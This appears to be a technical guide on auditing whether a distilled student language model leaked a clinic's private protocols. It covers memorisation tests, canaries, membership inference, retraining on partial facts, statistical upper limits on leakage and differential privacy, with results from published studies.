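Common phrases are the most frequent source of false positives. Many models will correctly complete "wash your hands with soap and water for at least". The clinic can use the withheld protocols to measure how predictable such text is in general, and a control student to measure how predictable a particular sentence is. To test wording, as with habits, it should use the control whose teacher read another clinic's protocols, because the decoy control may have learned the same sentences as the student. It should still use the decoy control to test numbers.

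Even a long match can mislead the tester if the text is also public. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced passages from four places in the book, including quotations from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which it had presumably learned elsewhere. The clinic's protocols also quote published text, in their case national guidelines. A control built on the same base model will have learned those guidelines too, so its $q$ for the quotation should be about as high as the student's.

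Public quotations in the withheld protocols can cause the opposite error. The newer book that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired with *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Those lines would have raised the threshold and hidden real memorisation, so the researchers removed them. They left quotations in the older books, which is reasonable for testing whether a model has memorised a text from any source. The clinic wants to know whether the text came from its store, so it should remove public quotations from both the used and the withheld protocols.

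Finally, the prompt may supply the answer. When asked to repeat a text, OLMo 2 copied passages it had never seen as often as passages from its training data. Less obviously, a protocol may give the extension twice, with the first mention inside the prefix, so the student only has to copy it. The clinic should discard any test passage whose prefix contains the target value.

Prompts that a computer has optimised to produce a chosen sentence are harder to judge, because the search can build the answer into a string that looks meaningless. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues re-ran a published procedure that counts a sentence as memorised if the search finds a prompt shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2, it succeeded on both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The success on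 Gretzky's line is therefore not evidence that the model memorised it, though it may well have. If the clinic uses such a search, it should search equally hard for a prompt that makes the student produce 4982, the decoy store's number, and disregard a success on 4417 if 4982 comes out as easily.

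## Why tests miss partial and paraphrased knowledge

Suppose the clinic has asked its closed-book questions, ranked its planted codes, compared used with withheld protocols and tried to extract passages, and the student never did better than the control. The clinic would like to conclude that nothing leaked. Its argument runs:

1. Leaked content would change the student's answers to some kind of question.
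2. The tests included questions of that kind.
3. The student's answers were no different from the control's.
4. Therefore, nothing leaked.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the clinic has observed only that the answers matched. It assumed that stored content always shows up in answers and that its tests prompted for the content in the right form. Research on how language models store facts gives reasons to doubt both.

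### Facts stored behind one wording

A model can recite a text perfectly and still fail simple questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography that stated their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work, always in that order. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked them the same questions about the other half.

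| Training text for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five rewordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions about half of the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

The model that scored 9.7% on the questions had memorised the biographies, since it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. A model five times as large, trained for more than twice as many passes, did no better.

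To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the employer classifier was about 2% accurate until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text instead of to the person's name, and a question supplies only the name. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, reached 33%, leaving an average of about 5% for the other five facts.

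The clinic's student trains on questions and answers, so questions should bring out the facts that staff ask for. A test is more likely to miss details that the teacher adds without being asked. Suppose every answer about a failed fridge reads "Move the vaccines to the backup fridge, write down the temperature, then ring 4417." The student may produce 4417 only after writing the other two instructions. A tester who asks for the number and allows only a bare answer would then miss it, even though a nurse who asks what to do about the fridge would see it.

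These models were trained only on biographies, so the result probably overstates the problem for a student built on a large pretrained model. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also made it easier to extract facts about people who had only one, and a pretrained model has already learned from a lot of varied text.

### Facts that work in one direction

Varied wording does not help if the parts of a fact always come in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings. The model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time.

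Scoring by probability did not reveal these facts either. Berglund and colleagues gave the model descriptions from facts it had learned with the name first, and found no detectable difference between the probabilities of the right name and a random one. The probability margins that help the clinic find weakly stored facts would have missed these. The comparison covered only 30 facts and three training runs per model size, so it could have overlooked a very small effect.

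For the clinic, the risk depends on the order of information in the teacher's answers. If they mention the fridge before the number, the question "What is extension 4417 for?" will probably fail. If they come from a phone list that gives each number before its purpose, the ordinary question about the fridge may fail, while someone who types "4417" gets the rest of the entry. Probes that test only one direction can miss facts the model recalls only in the other.

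In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods on four sets of reversal tasks. Models succeeded only when training had required them to predict the part of the fact that normally comes first. Their internal states looked as if they stored the two directions as separate entries, so a model that fails a reverse question may have no reverse entry. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-weight model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing the training data. The failure is therefore not a fixed limit of these models, and the clinic cannot assume that its student will have it.

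### Right answers that a model almost never writes

A model may also hold information about an answer that its output probabilities do not show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models, each with seven to nine billion weights, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing. They then scored every candidate with the model's output probabilities and with a classifier that reads the model's internal state. The classifier had been trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

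Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. On this measure, the classifier beat the best method based on output probabilities by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

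One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero. But the classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

The right answer ranks highest only when a trained classifier reads the model's internal state, not in the model's output probabilities. Summaries of this result can obscure that difference. Some of the classifier's success may also come from plausible guesses, since "Volvo Buses" is a sensible guess for anything called a Volvo. The experiment had no control model that had never learned the facts, which would show how often a sensible guess is enough. The clinic has such a control and can run the same classifier on it.

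A classifier that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that such classifiers scored poorly on models from which users could still extract the supposedly missing knowledge with the right prompts. A fact may be stored in the weights without affecting the internal state that a particular question produces.

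Larger models show a similar gap between storing facts and recalling them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that preceded it in the source, and as known only if the model answered four questions correctly, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without first writing out their reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

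These definitions widen the gap because a fact counts as stored after one success but as not known after one failure. The clinic should treat a fact as leaked if any reasonable question brings it out, so it would miss fewer facts than these figures suggest. But a tester who asks each question once, in one direction and with reasoning disabled, roughly recreates the conditions that produced the failures.

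Calderon and colleagues also found that models struggled with reversed questions when answering freely, but did as well on them as on direct questions when given multiple-choice options. This is compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe. The options put the missing name in the prompt, so the model can check each one in the direction it learned. Multiple choice can therefore reveal facts that free answers miss, despite the noise from guessing.

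### The sense without the wording

A student model that learned the rule about a second nurse as "get a colleague to check it" is unlikely to complete the protocol's sentence word for word, so exact-match extraction misses the rule. Planting a random string next to the rule doesn't help, because the teacher model drops the string when it rewords the text. For a similar reason, Lu and colleagues' loss test on reference answers did little better than chance under on-policy distillation.

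Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ISACL*, trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal state, after the prompt but before the model writes anything, whether its text will copy a copyrighted book. They labelled the 30% of training outputs with the most word overlap as copying and the 30% with the least as clean, and discarded the rest. With Llama 3.1 70B, the classifier was 94.48% accurate on literal copying. On stories that might borrow a book's characters or events, its accuracy was 46.67% to 63.33%, depending on the prompt and setting, and guessing would give about 50%.

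The best of those scores equals 19 out of 30. If the test set had only 30 items, guessing would do at least as well one time in ten. The story labels also came from word-overlap scores, which may misjudge a faithful paraphrase, so some of the detector's apparent errors could be labeling errors. The experiment shows that a detector built to find shared wording does not work for shared content, but it did not measure how much content the model had stored.

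Text that repeats most of a passage's wording falls between an exact copy and a free paraphrase. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100 invented passages of 100 tokens each in a collection of books. They included ten copies of each passage and replaced some of the tokens in nine of them. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-weight model on the books and used membership inference to tell the original passages from similar ones they had left out.

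| What the model trained on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

About 90% of the gain from repetition remained when four tokens were replaced, and about 30% remained when 32 were replaced. The clinic's five answers about extension 4417 could therefore reinforce one another even though no two are identical, and a tool that looks for exact duplicates would count each as a separate text. The decline also suggests that a test based on one wording becomes much less sensitive as the other wordings differ more from it. Shilov and colleagues replaced single tokens and kept the word order, whereas the clinic's teacher changes both, so testing with the protocol's own wording probably reveals less of what the student learned than even the third row implies.

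To find paraphrased knowledge, the clinic has to mark answers for meaning. A pharmacist, or a language model with the protocol in its prompt, can judge whether "get a colleague to check it" states the rule. The marker should not know whether an answer came from the student or the control. Otherwise, a generous marker would report many false leaks.

### Facts pieced together from hints

A student may learn some facts that no training answer states. Suppose the teacher never mentions a daily limit of 1,200 mg but approves requests for 1,100 and 1,150 mg and rejects requests for 1,250 and 1,300 mg. A student trained on these answers could learn roughly where the limit is.

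*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this ability directly with five tasks in which the fine-tuning data only implied a piece of information, and the evidence was scattered across many examples. The fine-tuned models could state the information and use it in new tasks without writing out any reasoning. They sometimes succeeded where a model with the same examples in its prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so more capable student models may be more prone to this kind of leak. The tasks were artificial, and nobody seems to have measured how often such leaks happen with ordinary documents.

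The clinic should therefore draw its questions from the protocols, not from the training answers. If it tested only facts that appear in the answers, it would exclude every fact the student had to infer. It would also exclude anything the student learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated questions, as in the soft-label experiments.

Testing for habits requires another kind of prompt. To check whether the student has learned to ask for a patient's weight before discussing a dose, the clinic can write short requests that leave out the weight and count how often the student and the control ask for it. A question such as "What is the maximum dose?" cannot show this habit. The clinic can also ask the student what it does before discussing a dose, since *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can infer and describe behaviour they learned in training.

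### Retraining on part of the facts

The strongest way to bring out knowledge that questions miss is to train the student to answer questions about some of the facts, then ask about the others. This practice may bring out facts that the student has stored but not learned to produce, but because it covers unrelated facts, it should barely help with those the student has not stored.

Deeb and Roger developed this method to test unlearning, which means training a model to forget something. They define a fact as absent from the weights if the weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. In symbols, $I(\theta; Y) = 0$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The clinic's decoy store applies the same idea.

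One study applied three unlearning methods to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to make it forget sets of facts, such as the years of major events. It then retrained the model on four-fifths of those facts (628 questions) and tested it on the other fifth (157 questions). For facts from the model's original training, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that an untouched model reached after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had still been in the weights.

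The clinic could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. Split the 400 test facts at random into two halves, keeping related facts together.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the student and a copy of the control on questions and answers about one half, with identical settings.
3. Ask both copies about the other half, and compare the results with their scores before fine-tuning.

If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the student's scores before and after, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the control's, the quantity of interest is

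$$\text{excess rise} = (s_1 - s_0) - (c_1 - c_0)$$

Suppose the student's score rises from 13% to 25% and the control's from 7% to 10%. The student has gained nine points more than the control, which widens the gap between them from six points to 15. The clinic would then estimate 1,500 leaked facts in the whole store instead of about 600, including 900 that the original questions missed. It can then repeat the procedure with the halves swapped, so that every fact is tested once.

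The decoy student is an awkward control for this test because retraining may help it recall 4982 and other decoy values, which would lower its score on the real ones and exaggerate the leak. The base model is a better control because it has no decoy values to recall, and the fine-tuning would teach it the answer format. If the clinic withheld some protocols at random and dropped the questions about them, it can make an even better comparison by asking the same retrained student about facts from used and withheld protocols.

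### Whether the retraining teaches the answers

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, so a higher score afterwards may reflect new learning. Deeb and Roger checked this using random birth years for invented people. They took a model that had never learned any of these birth years, fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Part of this small rise may come from selection, because they reported the highest accuracy across six learning rates, measured after each of six passes. The clinic should choose its settings in advance or select them in the same way for both models.

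The check worked because one person's birth year can't be inferred from another's. Protocol facts are less independent. If the training half gives a daily limit of 1,200 mg for a 20 kg child and the test half has a question about a 10 kg child, both models can infer 600 mg. If many extensions in the training half begin with 44, both models will start guessing numbers that do too.

A control does not fully correct for this. When the training half gives an answer away, both models get it right, so the question no longer tests whether the student had stored it. The student may also use the hints better than the control because it has learned how the clinic's protocols work, so its score could rise more even if it had not stored the individual facts. Deeb and Roger therefore require that someone could not realistically guess a fact from knowing all the others. They split one set of questions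 by subject, and in another set they removed questions that relied on the same information. The clinic can keep each protocol on one side of the split, group protocols that share a value, and drop doses that follow from a formula.

Training the student on 4417 itself and timing how quickly it learns the number would be simpler but much less informative. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), models edited to suppress a secret recovered it after one to three training steps on the secret, while the unedited model took two. Judging by speed can even make a model that never trained on something appear to know more about it than one that did. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports an experiment with BERT, an older language model, in which researchers removed its ability to recognise one category. The model needed about 252 updates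 to regain that ability, while a pretrained BERT that had never trained on the category needed only about 75.

Retraining on part of the facts can also miss facts that the student produces only after a particular lead-in. Allen-Zhu and Li used the same design, fine-tuning a model on questions about half of the people and testing it on the rest. When each person had one biography, this recovered only 9.7% of the answers, although the model had memorised them all.

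Retraining may also work less well on facts that a model learned through fine-tuning, as the clinic's student did. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the random birth years and then had it unlearn them, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy for two of the three unlearning methods. If the original accuracy was close to 100%, guessing alone would account for about 25%. Deeb and Roger suspect fine-tuning makes shallow changes that unlearning can reverse, in which case little knowledge was left to find. The clinic's student has not been through unlearning, so this result may not apply to it.

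Deeb and Roger got a more encouraging result in a harder test. They fine-tuned a model on birth years to 98% accuracy, changing only the first half of its layers, then trained the second half to hide some people's birth years but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. They caution that the method could still fail if a model hid each fact in a different place. Nobody seems to have tried it on a distilled student.

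### Cheaper ways to widen the questions

Before paying for extra training runs, the clinic should word each question several ways, reverse it where that makes sense, and let the student reason before answering. It should also give the student the teacher's own lead-in, "Move the vaccines to the backup fridge, write down the temperature, then ring", and check the next token. This is the cheapest way to find facts that the student can recall only from one wording, and the clinic already has the answers on file.

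The clinic can also ask the model whether a given answer is correct ("Is 4417 the extension for a failed vaccine fridge?") and measure the probability of "true". In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, this beat the other methods based on output probabilities in every setting. The clinic also needs to test wrong numbers for comparison, because models may accept almost any plausible answer. In the Volvo example, Gemma gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a score of 0.98.

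Hints help detect weakly stored values. If the student cannot produce 4417, the tester can supply "44" and ask for the rest. This raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so the clinic must give the control the same hint. Sampling each answer many times also helps, for the same reasons as in extraction, although Gekhman and colleagues found that even 1,000 samples can miss an answer.

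Each additional attempt also gives the control another chance to guess correctly. A model that guesses independently on four wordings of a yes-or-no question is right at least once 94% of the time. Counting any success as a leak therefore makes sense for phone numbers and unusual dose limits, which are hard to guess, but is useless for yes-or-no rules. For those, the clinic should compare average scores instead.

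### Where each test is blind

The table distinguishes five forms of absorption. "Verbatim" means the student can continue a passage word for word, and "single wording" means it produces a fact only after the lead-in it learned. The remaining columns cover rules and facts learned in other words, facts inferred from hints, and habits. Where the last column lists no study, the entry is a judgement based on how the test works.

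| Test | Verbatim | Single wording | Paraphrased | Inferred | Behavioural | Reason for the blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | Weak | Blind | Detects, if asked in the learned direction | Detects, if the questions come from the store | Blind | Allen-Zhu and Li's models recited biographies but failed questions about them, and Berglund and colleagues' models failed reversed questions |
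| Random-string canary | Detects | Detects, after the learned lead-in | Blind | Blind | Blind | The teacher's rewording removes the string |
| Invented-fact canary | Detects | Detects, after the learned lead-in | Detects | Blind, unless the clinic plants hints | Blind | It tests only the kind of fact that the clinic planted |
| Membership inference on the document's wording | Detects | Detects | Weak | Blind | Blind | Shilov and colleagues saw AUROC fall from 0.90 to 0.68 with a third of the tokens replaced |
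| Membership inference on the student's own text | Detects | Detects | Detects | Weak | Weak | Evidence scattered over many records leaves little trace of any one |
| Extraction by exact match | Detects | Detects, if the prefix is the learned lead-in | Blind | Blind | Blind | There is no fixed string to match, and the overlap-based detector that Zhang, Su and colleagues built fell to about chance on non-literal copying |
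| Retraining on part of the facts | Weak | Blind | Detects | Probably detects | Blind | The same design recovered 9.7% of single-wording facts for Allen-Zhu and Li, and factual questions do not test habits |

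## How much leakage a negative result can rule out

A negative result limits how much can have leaked only if the tester knows how often the test catches a real leak. For example, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* checked for leaked words by searching the student model's messages for ten words and phrases, including "secret", "hint" and "privileged info". This search would catch a student that mentions having had a hint, but not one that repeats what the hint said.

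### No correct answers in 400 questions

Suppose the clinic draws 400 of its 10,000 facts at random, asks about each with the search tool off, and the student gets none right. If the student could produce a share $k$ of all the facts, the chance of this result would be

$$(1-k)^{400}$$

which falls to 5% when $k$ is about 0.75%. The clinic can therefore be 95% confident that its questions would draw out no more than about 75 of the 10,000 facts. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit for $n$ questions is close to $3/n$.

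The questions may miss facts that the student has stored. If they catch only a share $s$ of leaked facts, known as the test's sensitivity, the limit becomes

$$k_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

With a sensitivity of 30%, the limit rises from 0.75% to 2.5%, or about 250 facts.

The sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the clinic got its 30% by catching 30 of 100 planted facts, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 21%. To stay 95% confident overall, the clinic can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two steps. The limit before correcting for sensitivity is then 0.92%, and dividing it by 0.21 gives about 4.3%, or 430 facts.

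The calculation also assumes that the clinic drew the facts at random. If it instead drew 80 protocols and asked about all five facts in each, it would still have 400 questions, but facts from the same protocol tend to leak together. In the worst case, the answers count as only 80 independent observations, and the limit before the sensitivity correction rises from 0.75% to 3.7%.

A limit of 250 leaked facts may be acceptable for phone extensions but not for the code to the controlled-drugs cupboard. The clinic should test every fact that must not leak, because a random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of missing any particular fact.

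### Training a copy that is known to leak

To measure sensitivity, the clinic needs a positive control, a copy of the student that it has trained on known facts. Invented facts with randomly drawn values, like those in the canaries, work best. *FictionalQA* (2025) offers a ready-made set of invented documents. Models reproduced almost none of the documents' wording before training on them, and almost none of the wording of held-out documents at any point.

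The clinic could train three copies, one for each form in which content might leak:

1. The first trains on exact sentences from the invented protocols.
2. The second trains on rewordings of those sentences.
3. The third learns from a teacher that reads the invented protocols, by the same distillation method as the real student.

The training data for each copy might include 100 planted facts that appear once each, 100 that appear five times each, and 20 that appear 25 times each. Another 100 facts are left out, to measure how often the copy guesses correctly. The 1,100 planted examples should replace some of the 50,000 real ones, so that the planted facts are as diluted as the real facts. The clinic then runs every test on every copy and records the smallest number of appearances that each test can detect.

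Suppose the closed-book questions detect 30 of the 100 distilled facts that appeared five times, but only 4 of the 100 that appeared once. Getting no correct answers to 400 questions would then rule out more than about 250 leaked facts that appeared five times, but nearly 1,900 that appeared once could still have leaked.

The copy never stored some of the 70 missed facts, and it stored others that the questions failed to bring out. Counting all 70 as failures of the test makes the upper limit on stored facts higher than it needs to be. The clinic could look for stored facts that the questions missed by retraining the copy on part of the planted facts. If that brought out 30 more, the questions would have caught half of the 60 facts known to be stored. But retraining can miss facts too, so 30% is still the safer detection rate to use.

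How much leakage a negative result can rule out also depends on the threshold for counting a hit. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues note that researchers who report memorisation prefer a low false-positive rate, even if they miss real cases. That is sensible for someone accusing a company of copying a book. A clinic that wants to rule out a leak should choose a looser threshold and subtract the hits it gets on facts that never appeared.

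### Models with text inserted a known number of times

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a large set of positive controls, published as *Hubble*. They trained pairs of models with one billion or eight billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair also trained on inserted book passages, invented biographies, chats and exam questions. They randomly assigned each inserted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. The insertions together made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

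They then tested whether a model's loss could separate texts that appeared a given number of times from texts that never appeared. These are the AUROC figures for the models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Text and model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 1 billion weights | 0.506 | 0.557 | 0.696 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Biographies, 8 billion weights | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
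| Book passages, 1 billion weights | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| Book passages, 8 billion weights | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Book passages, 8 billion weights, trained without the insertions | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |

The model in the last row never trained on any of the passages, so its figures show what chance alone can produce. They reach 0.545, so the 0.539 for a single copy could also be due to chance. With 16 copies, the same test works well on biographies in the larger model and hardly at all on book passages in the smaller one. A test therefore has no single detection limit, and the clinic has to measure its own.

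The limit also depends on the test. In the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss showed a significant effect for Wikipedia passages after four copies, while exact continuation showed one only after 16.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies, which are closer to what a student model gets from a teacher that answers in its own words. When the prompt contained the rest of a biography, the eight-billion-weight model picked out the missing detail every time after training on exact copies and 89% of the time after training on paraphrases. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high counts. The smaller model showed no sign of the biographies when it had to write the detail itself. After training on paraphrased exam questions, both sizes of model answered the original questions no better than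 chance.

Some tests failed to detect memorisation even of texts that appeared hundreds of times in the training data. Models could complete a person's identification number when given the whole biography, but not when given only the name. The researchers therefore describe their measurements as lower bounds on what the models had memorised.

One of their datasets also shows how a positive control can go wrong. Some of its examples shared the same first sentence, and random assignment gave some examples in these groups zero copies and others many. Models scored above 50% on examples they had supposedly never seen, while models trained without insertions scored near zero. At the clinic, the same problem would arise if two invented protocols shared a reset code and only one of them appeared in the training data.

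Training a separate model for every count and kind of text would take far more compute. Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with one category of text, to check whether the insertions interfered with one another, and the results matched those of the original model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also combines many experiments on training data in a single run. The clinic can save more compute by planting its canaries in the real student at several frequencies. If the student can't produce codes that appeared in 25 answers, its failure to produce real facts that appeared in five is little evidence that those facts didn't leak.

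### Simulated leaks that differ from real ones

A positive control measures sensitivity only to the kind of leak the tester planted, and a real leak may take another form. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much this can matter for a common method for detecting whether a model has trained on a public test. The method compares the model's accuracy on the original questions and on reworded versions, on the assumption that a model that memorised the test will do better on the original wording.

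In one experiment, four small models were each fine-tuned on 100 of 200 grade-school mathematics problems, using four random seeds. Compared with the other 100 problems, accuracy on the leaked problems rose by 25 percentage points in the original wording and by 19 points in unseen rewordings. The method measures only the difference between these gains, about six points, so it misses roughly three-quarters of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). For one model, the leak raised accuracy by 18 points, but the method gave −3 and would have missed the leak.

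Opoku and Banahene's first attempt on a set of multiple-choice science questions failed in a different way. The training examples ended with the letter of the right answer, but the test measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option. Training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.16, as if the leak had worked, but accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. When they trained on the text of the answer instead, the leak raised accuracy by 49 points. The clinic should therefore confirm that at least one test detects the planted facts at a high dose before it draws any conclusion from a test that doesn't detect them.

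Repeating a single sentence is also a poor way to plant a fact, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with their biographies. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), training for eight times as long did not make models any better at applying a fact taught this way. A clinic that planted facts this way could therefore underestimate how sensitive its questions are to facts learned from varied answers.

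Training directly on the protocols can cause the opposite error, because distilled students tend to memorise less. Borkar and colleagues found 494 texts that an ordinary model memorised in all three of its training runs but a distilled student memorised in none. If the clinic measured its extraction test's sensitivity on a model trained directly on the protocols, it would overestimate the test's sensitivity on its student. The third copy avoids this error, so the clinic should rely most on the sensitivity measured there.

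### "No significant difference"

The earlier split of 32 to 8 in the student's favour, on 400 questions, was strong evidence of a leak. Suppose the clinic had asked only 50 questions and found a split of 4 to 1. The gap would still be six percentage points, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 38% of the time. The clinic could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −3 to 15 points.

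An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The clinic states the largest leak it would tolerate, then assumes the leak is at least that large and looks for evidence against that assumption. The student passes only if the upper limit for the gap is below the tolerance. Equivalence tests usually set a tolerance in the other direction too, but the clinic doesn't need one because it isn't worried about a student that knows less than the control.

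Suppose the clinic will tolerate 500 leaked facts, or 5% of the store. With a sensitivity of 30%, a leak of that size would produce a gap of 1.5 points between the student and the control. Suppose the two get the same score on 400 questions, and each gets 10 right that the other missed. The standard error of the gap is 1.1 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.645 times that, or 1.8 points. The student fails because this limit is above 1.5 points, so 400 questions are too few to rule out the tolerated leak. At the same rate of disagreement, the clinic would need about 600 questions for the student to pass with a gap of exactly zero, and about 1,400 for an 80% chance of passing when nothing has leaked.

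The clinic should report the upper limit whether or not the student passes, because negative results can differ in how much leakage they rule out. Opoku and Banahene tested five open models on two benchmarks and found no sign of leakage in any of the ten cases. The upper limit was about five points or less in four of those cases, but around 20 in two others.

They also estimated how often their test would detect an advantage of a given size by adding one artificially to the models' real results. With 200 mathematics problems, the interval detected a five-point advantage 56% of the time and a ten-point advantage 95% of the time. A stricter rule, which also allowed for the possibility that rewording changes a problem's difficulty, detected the ten-point advantage only 5% of the time. Simulations like these need no extra training, but they show only whether the sample is large enough, not whether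 a real leak would change the models' answers.

### Combining several negative results

A clinic that runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of getting at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it here from 0.05 to 0.005. In Opoku and Banahene's ten cases, a second detector based on the models' confidence flagged one with a p-value of 0.017, which is above the corrected threshold.

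Correction can't fix a p-value that was already wrong. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) reports that a standard test for copying flagged 10 of 24 image generators that had reproduced nothing. The test compared its result with a normal curve that did not describe how clean generators behave. The clinic's randomly drawn codes and coin-flip withholding avoid this problem.

Correction also makes real leaks harder to find. A one-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a leak at the 5% level has only a 46% chance at the 0.5% level. Ten negative results after correction may therefore be weaker evidence than they appear. Corrected thresholds are right for deciding whether to announce a leak, but upper limits are more useful for showing how much leakage the tests have ruled out.

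The clinic can run free-answer questions and sentence completions on the same positive control and count the facts that at least one of the tests catches. Calculating the combined rate from the separate rates would require the tests' misses to be independent, which they rarely are, because both tests fail on weakly stored facts. If the questions catch 30% of leaked facts and the completions catch 25%, they would together catch 47.5% if their misses were independent. If the measured count is instead 35 of 100, no hits from either test on the 400 sampled facts gives a limit of about 2.1%, compared with 2.5% for the questions alone.

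Because of the same overlap, agreement between tests can be weak evidence. Opoku and Banahene's two methods both found no leak in nine of the ten cases. But both compare original questions with reworded ones, so neither would detect knowledge that carries over to the new wording.

An additional test helps most when it responds to different traces of leakage than the other tests do, and sometimes a small change in method is enough to achieve this. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026), a score averaged over the first 20 tokens of a planted text missed a change in a secret code because the last piece of the code was at position 23. In another case, about 99% of a change in the score came from the words before the secret, and the model could still reproduce the secret perfectly. The paper recommends scoring the whole secret separately from the words before it, sampling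 several outputs, and including both a thoroughly trained and an undertrained control.

### Differential privacy as a limit set in advance

An audit can show that at least a certain amount has leaked, but a better test might find more. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure that limits how far any one record can affect the result, whatever test someone later invents. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $S$,

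$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

$\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any outcome. The factor is at most 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and about 22,000 when it is 10. The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues consider an epsilon below 10 reasonable and one below 1 strong.

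These values limit how well membership inference can work. If a test has a false-positive rate of 1% and $\delta$ is negligible, it can correctly identify at most 2.7% of training records when epsilon is 1, and about 20% when epsilon is 3. When epsilon is 10, the limit is above 99.9%, so the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing at that false-positive rate. Actual attacks may fall far below the limit, but measuring the gap requires an audit.

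The guarantee covers one record, so how well it protects a fact depends on what the clinic counts as a record. If each question and answer is a record, extension 4417 appears in about five of them. Epsilon grows in proportion to the number of records, so an epsilon of 1 for one record becomes 5 for a group of five, and the factor rises from 2.7 to 148. For a protocol that 25 answers draw on, epsilon becomes 25, which gives no useful protection.

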